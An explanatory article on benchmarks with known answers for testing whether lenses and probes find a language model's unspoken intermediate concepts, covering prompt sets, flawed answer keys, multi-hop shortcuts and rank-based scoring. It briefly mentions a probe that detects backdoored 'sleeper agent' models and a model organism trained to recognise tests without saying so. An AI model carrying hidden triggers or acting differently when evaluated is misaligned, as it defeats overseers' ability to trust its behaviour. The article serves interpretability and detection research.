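# How benchmarks with known answers test whether interpretability tools find a language model's intermediate reasoning

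## Why tools that read a model's internals need tests with known answers

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Some researchers build reading tools, which turn a language model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into something a person can read. They want these tools because a model can work out steps that it never writes down. For example, a model asked about the currency of the boot-shaped country may answer "euro" without the word "Italy" appearing in the question or the reply. If the model reached that answer by first identifying the country, then "Italy" was an intermediate concept, and a good reading tool should find it in the activations.

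It is hard to check whether a tool finds a model's intermediate reasoning steps, because there is normally no independent record of what the model computed. To get around this, researchers build benchmarks with known answers. They set up a situation in which they know, or have strong reason to believe, what the model must be representing at some point, then apply the tool there and score its output.

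### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The language models behind today's AI assistants are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an OpenAI model used in much of the early work on tools that read a model's internals, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. In the largest GPT-2, this vector is 1,600 numbers long.

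Each layer has two working parts. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

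$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has made its addition, and where they leave out some rescaling for simplicity. At the first layer the residual stream holds little beyond the identity of the current token. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding $W_U$, which gives one score for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

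The model itself translates only the final vector into words, so reading tools are meant to translate the vectors at the intermediate layers.

When people ask what a model should be attending to at some point in a task, they mean the content it should be representing, such as "Italy" somewhere in the residual stream, rather than the attention modules. An attention weight shows how strongly a layer draws on an earlier position, but not what information it takes from there. Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance.

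### Probes, lenses and readers that answer in sentences

Linear probes came first. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs with and without some property, say passages in Spanish and passages in other languages, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activation:

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}).$$

High accuracy on fresh examples shows that a probe can decode the property from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A probe can also rely on a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a flexible enough probe may even learn meaningless patterns. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 training the same kind of probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtracting its accuracy from the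 accuracy on the real labels.

For some purposes, it is enough to show that a property can be decoded from a model's internals. Barez and colleagues describe a probe for "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The probe separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC above 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) But someone has to choose the property and label the examples, so a probe can only test for steps that someone already suspects.

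A lens needs no labels of that kind. It takes an intermediate activation and returns a ranked list of the whole vocabulary, so any single-token word can come up. Three lenses recur in the benchmarks, and they differ only in what they do to the activation before handing it to the unembedding:

| Lens | Readout at layer $\ell$ | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$ | No map |
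| Tuned lens | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$ | Training to match the model's final next-token prediction |
| Jacobian lens (J-lens) | $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$ | Average first-order effect of $h_\ell$ on present and later outputs |

Here "norm" is the model's own final rescaling step.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add to it, and the logit lens sets that addition to zero, as if the model stopped at layer $\ell$. On GPT-2 this gave sensible guesses well before the last layer. That wasn't guaranteed, because a model could rotate its residual stream at every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, but the logit lens would then produce gibberish. The post suggests that this doesn't happen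 in GPT-2 because each layer only adds to what is already there, and training favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist also notes that the lens shows "some of what is going on, not all of it".

Later models were less obliging. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens failed to elicit plausible predictions from several of them, partly because the layers represent the same features in different ways. Their tuned lens fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, choosing them to make the readout's probabilities as close as possible to the model's own final ones:

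$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\Vert\,p_\ell^{\text{tuned}})\,\big].$$

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The tuned lens predicts the output much better than the logit lens does, but it learns only to make that prediction.

The J-lens starts from a different quantity. Nudge the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the final-layer vectors shift at that position and at every later one. For small nudges the shift is a matrix times the nudge, and that matrix is the Jacobian. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, average it:

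$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average runs over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and over all pairs of a position $t$ with itself or a later position $t'$. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with effects specific to that prompt, and averaging over many prompts keeps the general part. Including later positions lets the lens detect a concept that the model may not express until later in the text. When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

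It is not obvious why an averaged derivative should make a good dictionary. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, in which the J-lens approximates the best linear readout of the outputs the model is heading towards. The approximation gets worse when the later layers act nonlinearly and when the activations depart from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, both of which happen to some degree in real networks.

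*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the J-lens to the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The logit lens gives vague continuations such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, then "spider" and "legs" after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. In the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, after which "legs" and "claws" rank higher. "Spiders" is a poor guess at the word after "has", but it looks like a very good record of a step on the way to "eight legs".

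All three lenses rank only single tokens. If the vocabulary splits "photoperiodism" into pieces, a lens might show "photo", and nobody could tell which longer word it belonged to. Free-text readers avoid this limit by passing the activation to a language model that describes it in sentences or answers questions about it. However, Barez and colleagues warn that existing readers often reconstruct the original prompt and answer from that.

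### Why a plausible readout is weak evidence

*J-Space* cautions that the list in its own spider example looks convincing because we already know the intended answer. The same caution applies to other examples. A lens returns a ranked list at every layer and position, so a prompt of 100 tokens in a model with 48 layers produces 48,000 entries, even counting only the top ten in each list. Someone who knows what they hope to see will often find a fitting entry among them, and the example chosen for the paper is one where they found it.

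Barez and colleagues list this kind of cherry-picking among the field's standing problems, along with missing failure cases and missing comparisons against simple alternatives. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) had already argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that building intuition from individual examples had in some cases produced illusory progress, and they asked researchers to state hypotheses that could turn out false. A finding about BERT, a language model from Google, shows how the illusion arises. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recounts that Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated particular neurons. The neurons seemed to have clear meanings on one dataset but to be doing something completely different on another.

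Careful sampling of examples would address selection bias, but a lens could still return the input instead of an intermediate step. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, two openly available language models, the logit lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the current input token. If the prompt mentions Italy and the lens returns "Italy", the readout is no evidence that the model worked anything out.

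A lens may also show the model's final answer early instead of the intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues give a two-step prompt on which the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then the answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. It predicts the output accurately but is nearly useless for finding the intermediate step. In the early layers, it improves on the logit lens only because of the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every prompt.

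The token a model goes on to predict is always available as an answer key, so lenses can be graded by how well they agree with it. On that measure, the tuned lens does best at every depth, and the J-lens does worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect", since they did not build the J-lens to anticipate the output. They are probably right, but the same defense could be made for any tool that scored poorly. Settling the question requires cases in which the intermediate concept is known and differs from both the input and the output.

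Nobody knows the true computation in a large model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says researchers have commonly treated a first description of what a component does as a conclusion rather than a hypothesis, and it includes testing on ground truth among the remedies. The best-known warning comes from neuroscience. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording emulated the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor microprocessor used in early home computers, running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and applied a wide range of popular neuroscience methods to it. According to *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020), every method gave results strikingly similar to those from real nervous systems, but none revealed how the chip works. The failure was visible only because engineers already understood the chip, and similar results from a brain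 might well have passed for progress.

### The missing scoreboard

Benchmarks protect most of machine learning from this sort of self-deception. A new image-recognition method gets a score on ImageNet, a new language model gets one on MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam), and researchers tend to drop ideas that don't raise the score. They can work quickly and be a little careless about statistics because the benchmark will catch many of their mistakes. One argument in the field is that interpretability has adopted these habits without the protection, since no public score measures whether anyone now understands a network's internals. On this view, several techniques, such as saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that seem to drive an output), attracted great enthusiasm one after another, then stalled when follow-up work found that much of the apparent insight was noise or specific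 to chosen settings. Proponents of this argument advise researchers to ask, before publishing, where they could be fooling themselves and what concrete test would reveal it.

An obvious way to score these tools is to run them on models whose workings are known and check whether they recover those workings. Other fields ordinarily do this, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) describes testing on data with a known ground truth as a standard and important part of developing any method. In interpretability, the same idea led to InterpBench, a collection of models trained to contain known circuits.

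The reply to this is a dilemma. If researchers train the model in a realistic way, they cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, they know what is inside, but the forcing may have produced a model unlike any that people use, and a tool that works on it may fail elsewhere. Those who press the dilemma still think such tests well worth building. What they deny is that a rising score on one of them can replace ordinary scientific care in the way that a rising score on MMLU nearly can. That seems correct, although how much it costs depends on where the known answer comes from. The benchmarks use four sources:

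- The task requires it: Gurnee and colleagues, for instance, assembled six sets of prompts that a model should be able to answer only by way of a particular unspoken concept.
- The prompt instructs it: the researcher tells the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies out an unrelated sentence, and then looks for fruit in the activations.
- Training planted it: the researcher builds a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known rule, secret or disposition.
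- Repeated sampling reveals it: the researcher has the model continue the same piece of written reasoning many times and takes the label from what the continuations have in common or how often they reach a given answer.

The second problem, that the model is artificial, mainly affects benchmarks with planted answers. Prompts that require or request a concept can run on an ordinary production model, so realism is less of a worry, but the model may never have represented the concept. For example, a model may have memorised that the boot-shaped country uses the euro without ever representing Italy. A lens that doesn't show "Italy" is then correct, but the benchmark marks it wrong. A model can also ignore an instruction to think about lemons. When labels come from repeated sampling, it is uncertain whether a pattern across many continuations was already present in the activations when the tool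 read them.

Even an imperfect answer key can separate readouts that would otherwise look equally good. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model trained to recognise tests without saying so, and uses a marker in the model's output as the known answer. The researchers tested how well J-lens scores at the start of the model's turn predicted the marker. The readout adopted from Anthropic reached a median AUC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, barely better than guessing. A second readout, which used the same lens at the same position but an extended list of words, reached 0.717.

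## Six sets of prompts with a known unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of synthetic prompts. For each prompt, they picked one or more known concepts and one token position at which to apply the lens and look for them. Anthropic released the prompts with *jacobian-lens*, the study's code. There are 551 prompts in all, according to the counts in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which reuses the sets on Mamba, a family of recurrent language models.

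| Set | Prompts | What the model must work out | Known concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 93 | A fact about something the prompt describes without naming | The thing described |
| Multilingual | 107 | An answer in a language other than English | Steps towards the answer, in English |
| Order of operations | 55 | The result of a calculation with several steps | The results of the earlier steps |
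| Poetry | 98 | The second line of a rhyming couplet | The rhyme word |
| Association | 102 | What a passage is about | The concept the passage leaves unstated |
| Typo | 96 | What a misspelled word should be | The intended word |

The study's main text gives examples of several of these kinds. In the multihop example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the unspoken concept is "spider". The multilingual example is a question in Chinese about the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answers 大 ("big"), and on the way to that answer the J-lens shows "opposite", "big" and "Chinese" in English. The order-of-operations example, "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", requires computing 21 and then 42 before the answer, 49. The released prompts also often have more than one known concept. Order-of-operations prompts have two on average, and multilingual prompts have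 four.

The poetry set relies on the model planning ahead. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," the model continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." It has to choose "fight" early for the preceding words to lead up to it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore apply the lens at the newline between the two lines and look for the rhyme word there.

In the association set they apply it at a period. To invent an example, a passage about black suits, lilies and a hushed church would have "funeral" as its concept. Looking at a period makes sense because models may use punctuation to summarise the text before it. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an invited review that includes a partial replication, mentions this hypothesis. The typo set is about correcting misspellings, so a prompt containing "recieve" would presumably have "receive" as its concept.

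Periods and newlines are also useful because the token that follows them reveals little about the concept, so a lens that merely predicts the next token is very unlikely to name the concept by accident. In the other four sets, the next token is more informative.

### One scenario written out

The usage example in *jacobian-lens* has the same form as a multihop prompt. Written as a record, it looks like this:

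| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is |
| Intermediate concept | Italy |
| Expected output | euro |
| Readout position | Second-last token ("boot") |

The model needs two facts here: that the boot-shaped country is Italy, and that Italy uses the euro. "Boot" completes the description, so it is the first position where the model has enough information to identify the country. The next token is "is", so a lens that shows "Italy" at "boot" cannot be predicting the next word. The benchmark applies the lens at "boot" in every layer and checks how high "Italy" ranks.

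The expected output in the record may not be the model's next token. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a page on Hugging Face, gives results for this prompt on Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. After "is", the model's most likely next tokens were "the" and "called", with "Euro" third. The model would probably have continued with "the euro", but a script that accepted only "euro" as the next token would mark it wrong.

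### What the three conditions exclude

Gurnee and colleagues require that the concept not appear in the prompt. Otherwise a lens could score by repeating the prompt, which the logit lens does in some models. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reuses the multihop and association sets but drops one multihop prompt that contains the concept.

A prompt can also contain a concept's meaning without containing the word itself. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial that applies the method to the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, includes the French prompt "La saison après l'été est l'" ("the season after summer is"). In the middle layers, the J-lens ranks the English word "season" near the top. That word only translates "saison", so I would count it as a repetition of the prompt in another language rather than a step of reasoning. The Chinese prompt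 about opposites avoids this problem, at least for "big", since the question contains only the word for "small". Typo prompts have a different problem, because "recieve" is spelled almost the same as "receive".

The concept must also differ from the output, so that a lens gets no credit for skipping ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens tends to do. In the boot example, finding "euro" doesn't count. "Output" has to mean the next token here, because in the poetry set the model later writes "fight" at the end of the line. Finding "fight" at the newline is evidence of a plan. But the J-lens was designed to pick up words that the model may say later, so the poetry set comes closer than the others to testing the J-lens by its own definition.

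The last condition is that the concept must be a single-token word, because none of the three lenses can identify anything longer. Whether a word is one token depends on the model's vocabulary, so a set may meet the condition for one model but not for another. When *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* tested a model called Mamba-2 on the six sets, every scored concept in five of them had a single-token form, but only 394 of 428 did in the multilingual set. Scores for different models can therefore come from slightly different tests.

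These conditions apply to the wording of the prompt and its answer. They don't establish that the model represents the concept, which the benchmark depends on.

### How the answer key can go wrong

The simplest failure is that the model can't do the task. On the French prompt, Qwen3.5-0.8B gave 67% of its probability to "année" ("year") and about 3% to "automne" ("autumn"), the right answer. When *The Jacobian lens* ran all six released sets on this model, both the J-lens and the logit lens scored near the floor on poetry and association. This could mean that the lenses are poor at finding plans and themes, or equally that a model this small doesn't plan its rhymes.

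The replication in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* had the same ambiguity, though it used a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer's team wrote new prompts suited to the model's abilities. The multilingual and typo results replicated, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not. The reviewer thought experimenter error or a weaker model could plausibly explain both failures. The reviewer advises anyone testing a lens to write multihop questions that their model can answer without written reasoning.

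Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly helps, but it also discards useful prompts on which the model retrieved the intermediate concept but answered wrong. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier studies found that models often retrieve this concept correctly and then fail to use it in the higher layers. A lens that shows the concept on such a prompt is correct, even though the model's final answer is wrong.

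It is better to check the hidden content separately. *oracle-lens eval suite* (2026), a small first run of a benchmark built around bugs in code, does this with a version of Qwen. To show that the model has worked out what the buggy code does, the benchmark keeps an item only if the model gives the faulty output at least four times in five when asked what the code prints. To show that the model would not simply have mentioned the bug, the benchmark has it continue the file 11 times and rejects strict items if any continuation names, explains or fixes the bug. Well-known bugs failed this second check because the model revealed them in 5 to 10 of the 11 continuations. The benchmark also includes 24 versions of its items without the bug, where any reported bug is a false alarm.

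The same approach would work for the boot prompt. A researcher could ask the model which country is shaped like a boot, then ask what currency Italy uses, and drop the prompt if the model gets either answer wrong. Two correct answers wouldn't prove that the model combines the facts in the scenario, but they would rule out the possibility that a readout is blank because the model doesn't know one of them.

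Synonyms can also distort the score. In layers 18 to 26 of Qwen3-8B, the boot prompt brought up 意大利 (Chinese for "Italy"), "Italy" and "Italian". A person reading that list would say the lens had found the country, but a script looking only for "Italy" would record a worse rank than the readout deserves, and on another prompt it might record a miss. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* accepts a word with or without a leading space or a capital letter, but this matching still wouldn't count "Italian", "Italia" or 意大利 as "Italy".

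Accepting all of these words would give a lens more chances to match one by luck, and they don't all mean the same thing. "Italian", for example, might refer to the language. The problem is worst for association prompts, because several words can describe a passage's theme equally well. My invented funeral passage could just as reasonably bring up "grief", "burial" or "mourning". In the Qwen 3.6 27B replication, each association prompt had a single correct answer and the scores looked poor, but when the reviewer inspected examples by hand, relevant words ranked much higher than others. The reviewer counted the set as a success on that basis, which may well be fair, but it relies on the human judgement that a fixed answer key was supposed to remove.

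The readout position can also be wrong. The review gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". On its account of how models recall facts, the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the prompt mentions a sport. Later positions then use whichever of these facts are relevant. A lens at the final token might therefore miss something that was clearly present several tokens earlier. In the boot prompt, "Italy" may be easier to find at "boot" than at "is".

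Searching every position would catch more of these cases, but it would also produce many more lists in which the right word could appear by chance. I think fixing one position in advance is better for a benchmark. A miss then counts against the lens at that position, but is weaker evidence that the concept was absent from the model.

### Answering without the unspoken step

The most serious problem for the answer key is that a model may get the right answer another way, such as through a memorised link between the clue and the answer. Researchers who study latent multi-hop reasoning, in which a model combines facts without writing down the intermediate step, have worked on this problem for some time. They call the intermediate concept the bridge entity.

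In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. For the first step, they tested whether an indirect description of Wonder increased the model's internal recall of him, compared with a description of someone else. For the second, they tested whether increasing that recall led the model to make better use of its stored information about him. They found evidence of the full two-step route in more than 80% of prompts for some types of question, but on average the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models did better on the first step but not on the second.

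This is fairly encouraging for a lens benchmark, which requires only that the model take the first step. It's less encouraging for treating the concept as part of the reasoning, since the model may identify Stevie Wonder and then reach the answer some other way.

The study didn't rule out memorised combinations. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a dataset called SOCRATES to do so. One of their examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in Scarlett Johansson's birth year. In their notation, the question combines two relations:

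$$r_1(e_1)=e_2,\qquad r_2(e_2)=e_3.$$

Here $e_1$ is Johansson, $e_2$ is her birth year, 1984, and $e_3$ is the United States. The benchmark is meant to make the model go through $e_2$, but the model can bypass it in two ways. If Johansson and the United States often appear together in the training data, the model can associate $e_1$ with $e_3$ directly. It can also answer "United States" regardless of $e_1$, because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

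To remove the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues took pairs of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora. They used these corpora as a stand-in because they couldn't inspect most models' training data, and they used Google searches as a further check. They also dropped cases where a name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" does for the United States.

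To remove the second shortcut, they deleted the identifying information from each question. If a model still answered correctly when asked about "the year the person was born", with no person named, they excluded that case for that model. They also excluded answers in which the model wrote out the bridge entity or listed several candidates. The measure they report is

$$\text{latent composability}=\frac{\text{cases with both single facts and the two-step answer correct}}{\text{cases with both single facts correct}},$$

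computed on the cases that remain.

SOCRATES has 7,232 cases, and the team tested 41 models on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% and GPT-4o scored 7.6%, but GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. So the models had the facts and could combine them, but seldom did so without writing out the steps.

The models' scores varied greatly with the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% when the bridge entity was a country and 6.7% when it was a year, while GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 5.7%. About 96% of the dataset consists of year questions, so the overall averages mostly reflect performance on those. The country figures are based on at most 166 cases because the filters removed so many of the others. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact country percentages, but the gap is far too large to be explained by sampling error.

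Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. Patchscopes copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model generate a description of it. They took the activation from the last token of the description, the same position where the boot example applies the lens. Patchscopes found country bridges more often than year bridges. A good lens would therefore score poorly on a multihop set full of birth years, because there would often be nothing to find.

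To test for shortcuts, the team built a comparison dataset with nearly the same mix of questions but without the filters, and composability was about three times as high. They also checked an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, against one open training corpus. For 85% of its questions, the starting entity and the answer appeared together in the same document. This was true of 414 of the 468 questions about the currency of a celebrity's country and all 468 about the capital. Appearing in the same document doesn't prove that a model used the shortcut, but it makes a correct answer poor evidence that the model took the unspoken step.

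The boot prompt's bridge is a country, the kind of bridge that models handle best, but shortcuts are often available for currency questions. The three conditions that Gurnee and colleagues state for their sets rely on interventions, which test whether changing the concept changes the answer. They do not include a search for documents containing both the clue and the answer.

There is still evidence that models can do two-step reasoning silently. OLMo 7B's training data are public, so Yang and colleagues could check every sequence the model was trained on. They found 110 cases in which it could recall both facts at some point and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered the combined question at some point in 13 of them, and in 12 of those it had learned the single facts first. Training a model on an invented fact, such as that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, gives similar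 evidence. The model can often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language, and it can't have memorised that combination.

### What later work adds

Filtering out memorised combinations does not settle how a model reaches its answer, because the model may still use a shortcut to answer a new combination. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studied transformers trained on artificial two-step problems. Adding a simple task to the training data, in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself, enabled the transformers to answer combinations outside the training distribution. The researchers found that the one-layer solution was a kind of shortcut and did not regard it as step-by-step reasoning, although success on such combinations would normally count as good evidence of two-step reasoning. They also report signs of widespread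 shortcut-like memorisation in modern language models, but results from an artificial setting can't show how often large models use shortcuts to answer new combinations.

The review describes a route of this kind for "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might work out in parallel that the answer is a capital city and that champagne has to do with a general "Frenchness", then add the two to get "Paris", without ever identifying France and looking up its capital. The word "France" might then appear in the lens because it shares the French component. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely in Claude, based on Gurnee and colleagues' interventions. But on the new multihop questions for Qwen 3.6 27B, intervening on the answer worked better than intervening on the intermediate concept. The reviewer attributes this to the questions being too easy and including pairs like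 France and Paris, whose representations are linearly related.

Earlier work took concepts appearing in a sensible order across layers as a sign that models resolve one hop after another. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that this order is better explained by which facts the model is most likely to recall at which positions. For example, the first bridge entity is usually easier to decode at the subject's position than later entities are at the final token, so researchers are most likely to observe the expected order. The paper's interventions suggest that direct recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions. If so, the answer key is least trustworthy on small open models, which are also the easiest for outside researchers to test.

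Recent models still have this problem. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. The models combined up to three facts at least 94% of the time when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they combined two only 37 to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time, even though they had memorized every fact. Multihop prompts like the boot example also require the model to recall the facts from memory.

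Models trained on less data can fail even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave its models three birth years, three statements each saying that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question that required following one link. Guessing would score 33.3%, and none of the models with 8 billion parameters reliably did better after training on a trillion tokens. Changing the wording or the answer format didn't help.

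The best evidence that a model takes the steps comes from arithmetic, where memorising every combination is harder. Gurnee and colleagues tracked the J-lens ranks of the three results through Claude Opus 4.5 on the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The number 21 ranked first about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. If the model simply recalled 49, there would be no reason to expect 21 to appear, let alone before 42. The reviewer found this ordering particularly compelling, although arithmetic was one of the two tasks whose results failed to replicate on Qwen.

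## Scoring a lens by where it ranks the known word

We can follow 21, 42 and 49 as they rise through the layers on one prompt, but comparing three lenses on 551 prompts requires a number. Gurnee and colleagues score each lens from 0 to 1 on each set, based only on how high it ranks the known concepts.

### From ranks to one number

The calculation starts with a single concept, such as "Italy" in the boot prompt. Applying the lens at the readout position gives one ranked list of the vocabulary per layer, and "Italy" has a rank in each list. Only the best rank counts. If "Italy" comes 900th in layer 10, 4th in layer 20 and 60th in layer 30, and no higher anywhere else, then

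$$r=\min_{\ell}\,\mathrm{rank}_\ell(\text{Italy})=4.$$

A lens recovers a concept at $k$ if $r\le k$, and pass@k is the share of the set's concepts that it recovers. In this example, the lens recovers "Italy" at $k=5$ and $k=10$ but not at $k=1$. Because pass@k is calculated over concepts rather than prompts, a multilingual prompt with four known concepts counts four times as much as a prompt with one.

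Any single $k$ would be an arbitrary cut-off. At $k=1$, a lens that always ranks the concept second gets nothing. At $k=1000$, a lens gets full credit for words that nobody would notice in a list. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compute pass@k over a range of values, plot it against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve. They normalise the area so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $K$ is the largest $k$ counted, the score is

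$$S=\frac{1}{\ln K}\int_{0}^{\ln K}\text{pass@}k\;\,d(\ln k).$$

For a single concept, pass@k is 0 until $k$ reaches $r$ and 1 from there on. The area is then the distance from $\ln r$ to $\ln K$, and dividing by the full width gives

$$\frac{\ln K-\ln r}{\ln K}=1-\frac{\ln r}{\ln K},$$

or 0 if $r$ is larger than $K$. The score for a set is the average of these contributions. With an illustrative $K$ of 1000, four concepts might contribute as follows:

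| Best rank | Contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0.47 |
| 2000 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **0.57** |

The logarithm makes ratios matter. Falling from 1st to 10th costs a third of a point, and so does falling from 100th to 1000th.

If every rank beyond $K$ counts as $K$, the mean score equals $1-\ln G/\ln K$, where $G$ is the geometric mean of the ranks. The geometric mean of 1, 4, 40 and 1000 is 20, so a lens that ranked all four words 20th would also score 0.57. However, someone reading top-ten lists would see two of the four words with the first lens and none with the second.

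The score also depends on $K$. The same four ranks give 0.47 when $K$ is 100 and 0.66 when $K$ is 10,000. This isn't a problem when one team compares several lenses using the same $K$, but scores from different teams are comparable only if the teams used the same $K$.

### What the best rank leaves out

Taking the best layer gives every lens many chances. Suppose a useless lens put the vocabulary in random order at each layer. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 50,257 tokens, the chance that a given word reaches the top $k$ at least once would be

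$$1-\left(1-\frac{k}{50{,}257}\right)^{48}.$$

That is about 1% for the top ten but 62% for the top 1000. With a $K$ of 1000, the useless lens would score about 0.11. A real lens has fewer independent chances because neighbouring layers give similar lists. A larger vocabulary also lowers the figure. Still, a score slightly above 0 may be no better than chance.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, address this problem when testing a lens for whole phrases. They fix the range of middle layers before the evaluation, then calculate what randomly shuffled lists would score under the same best-of-layers rule. Adding this chance baseline to the six sets would take almost no extra work.

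The best rank also leaves out where the concept appeared and in how many layers. A lens that shows "Italy" in thirty layers scores the same as one that shows it in a single late layer. Gurnee and colleagues tried J-lenses that include only an activation's effect at its own position, not at later ones. These scored only slightly better than the logit lens, although their readouts looked better in the earlier layers. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains that concepts usually persist into the late layers, where the logit lens works well, so it can score well without finding them earlier. But the earlier layers may be the ones that matter to someone trying to follow the order of a model's steps.

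*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* accounts for persistence by counting the combinations of layer and token position at which a known concept reaches the lens's top ten. On Qwen3-8B, the standard J-lens averaged 40.1 such combinations per prompt on the multilingual set, 16.6 on multihop and 4.7 on association. Longer prompts and prompts with more known concepts have more chances to add to the count, so it is a poor way to compare sets. It is better suited to comparing two versions of a lens on the same set.

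### Wrong words cost nothing

Neither measure penalises a lens for the other words it shows. At one position, the top ten words from each of 48 layers fill 480 places. At $k=10$, a lens gets full credit for "Italy" if the word appears in any of those places, regardless of what fills the other 479.

In *JLence*, a self-published reproduction of the J-lens on small open models, one prompt asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The J-lens brings up "France" and "Paris" in the middle layers, but also "Rome", "Venice" and "Italy". Someone who knows the answer will pick out "France" immediately, but someone who doesn't would have trouble telling from the list whether the model was working out France or Italy. A ranked list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other, even when they are correct. *The Jacobian lens* warns that a readout is "a bag of concepts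 with no binding".

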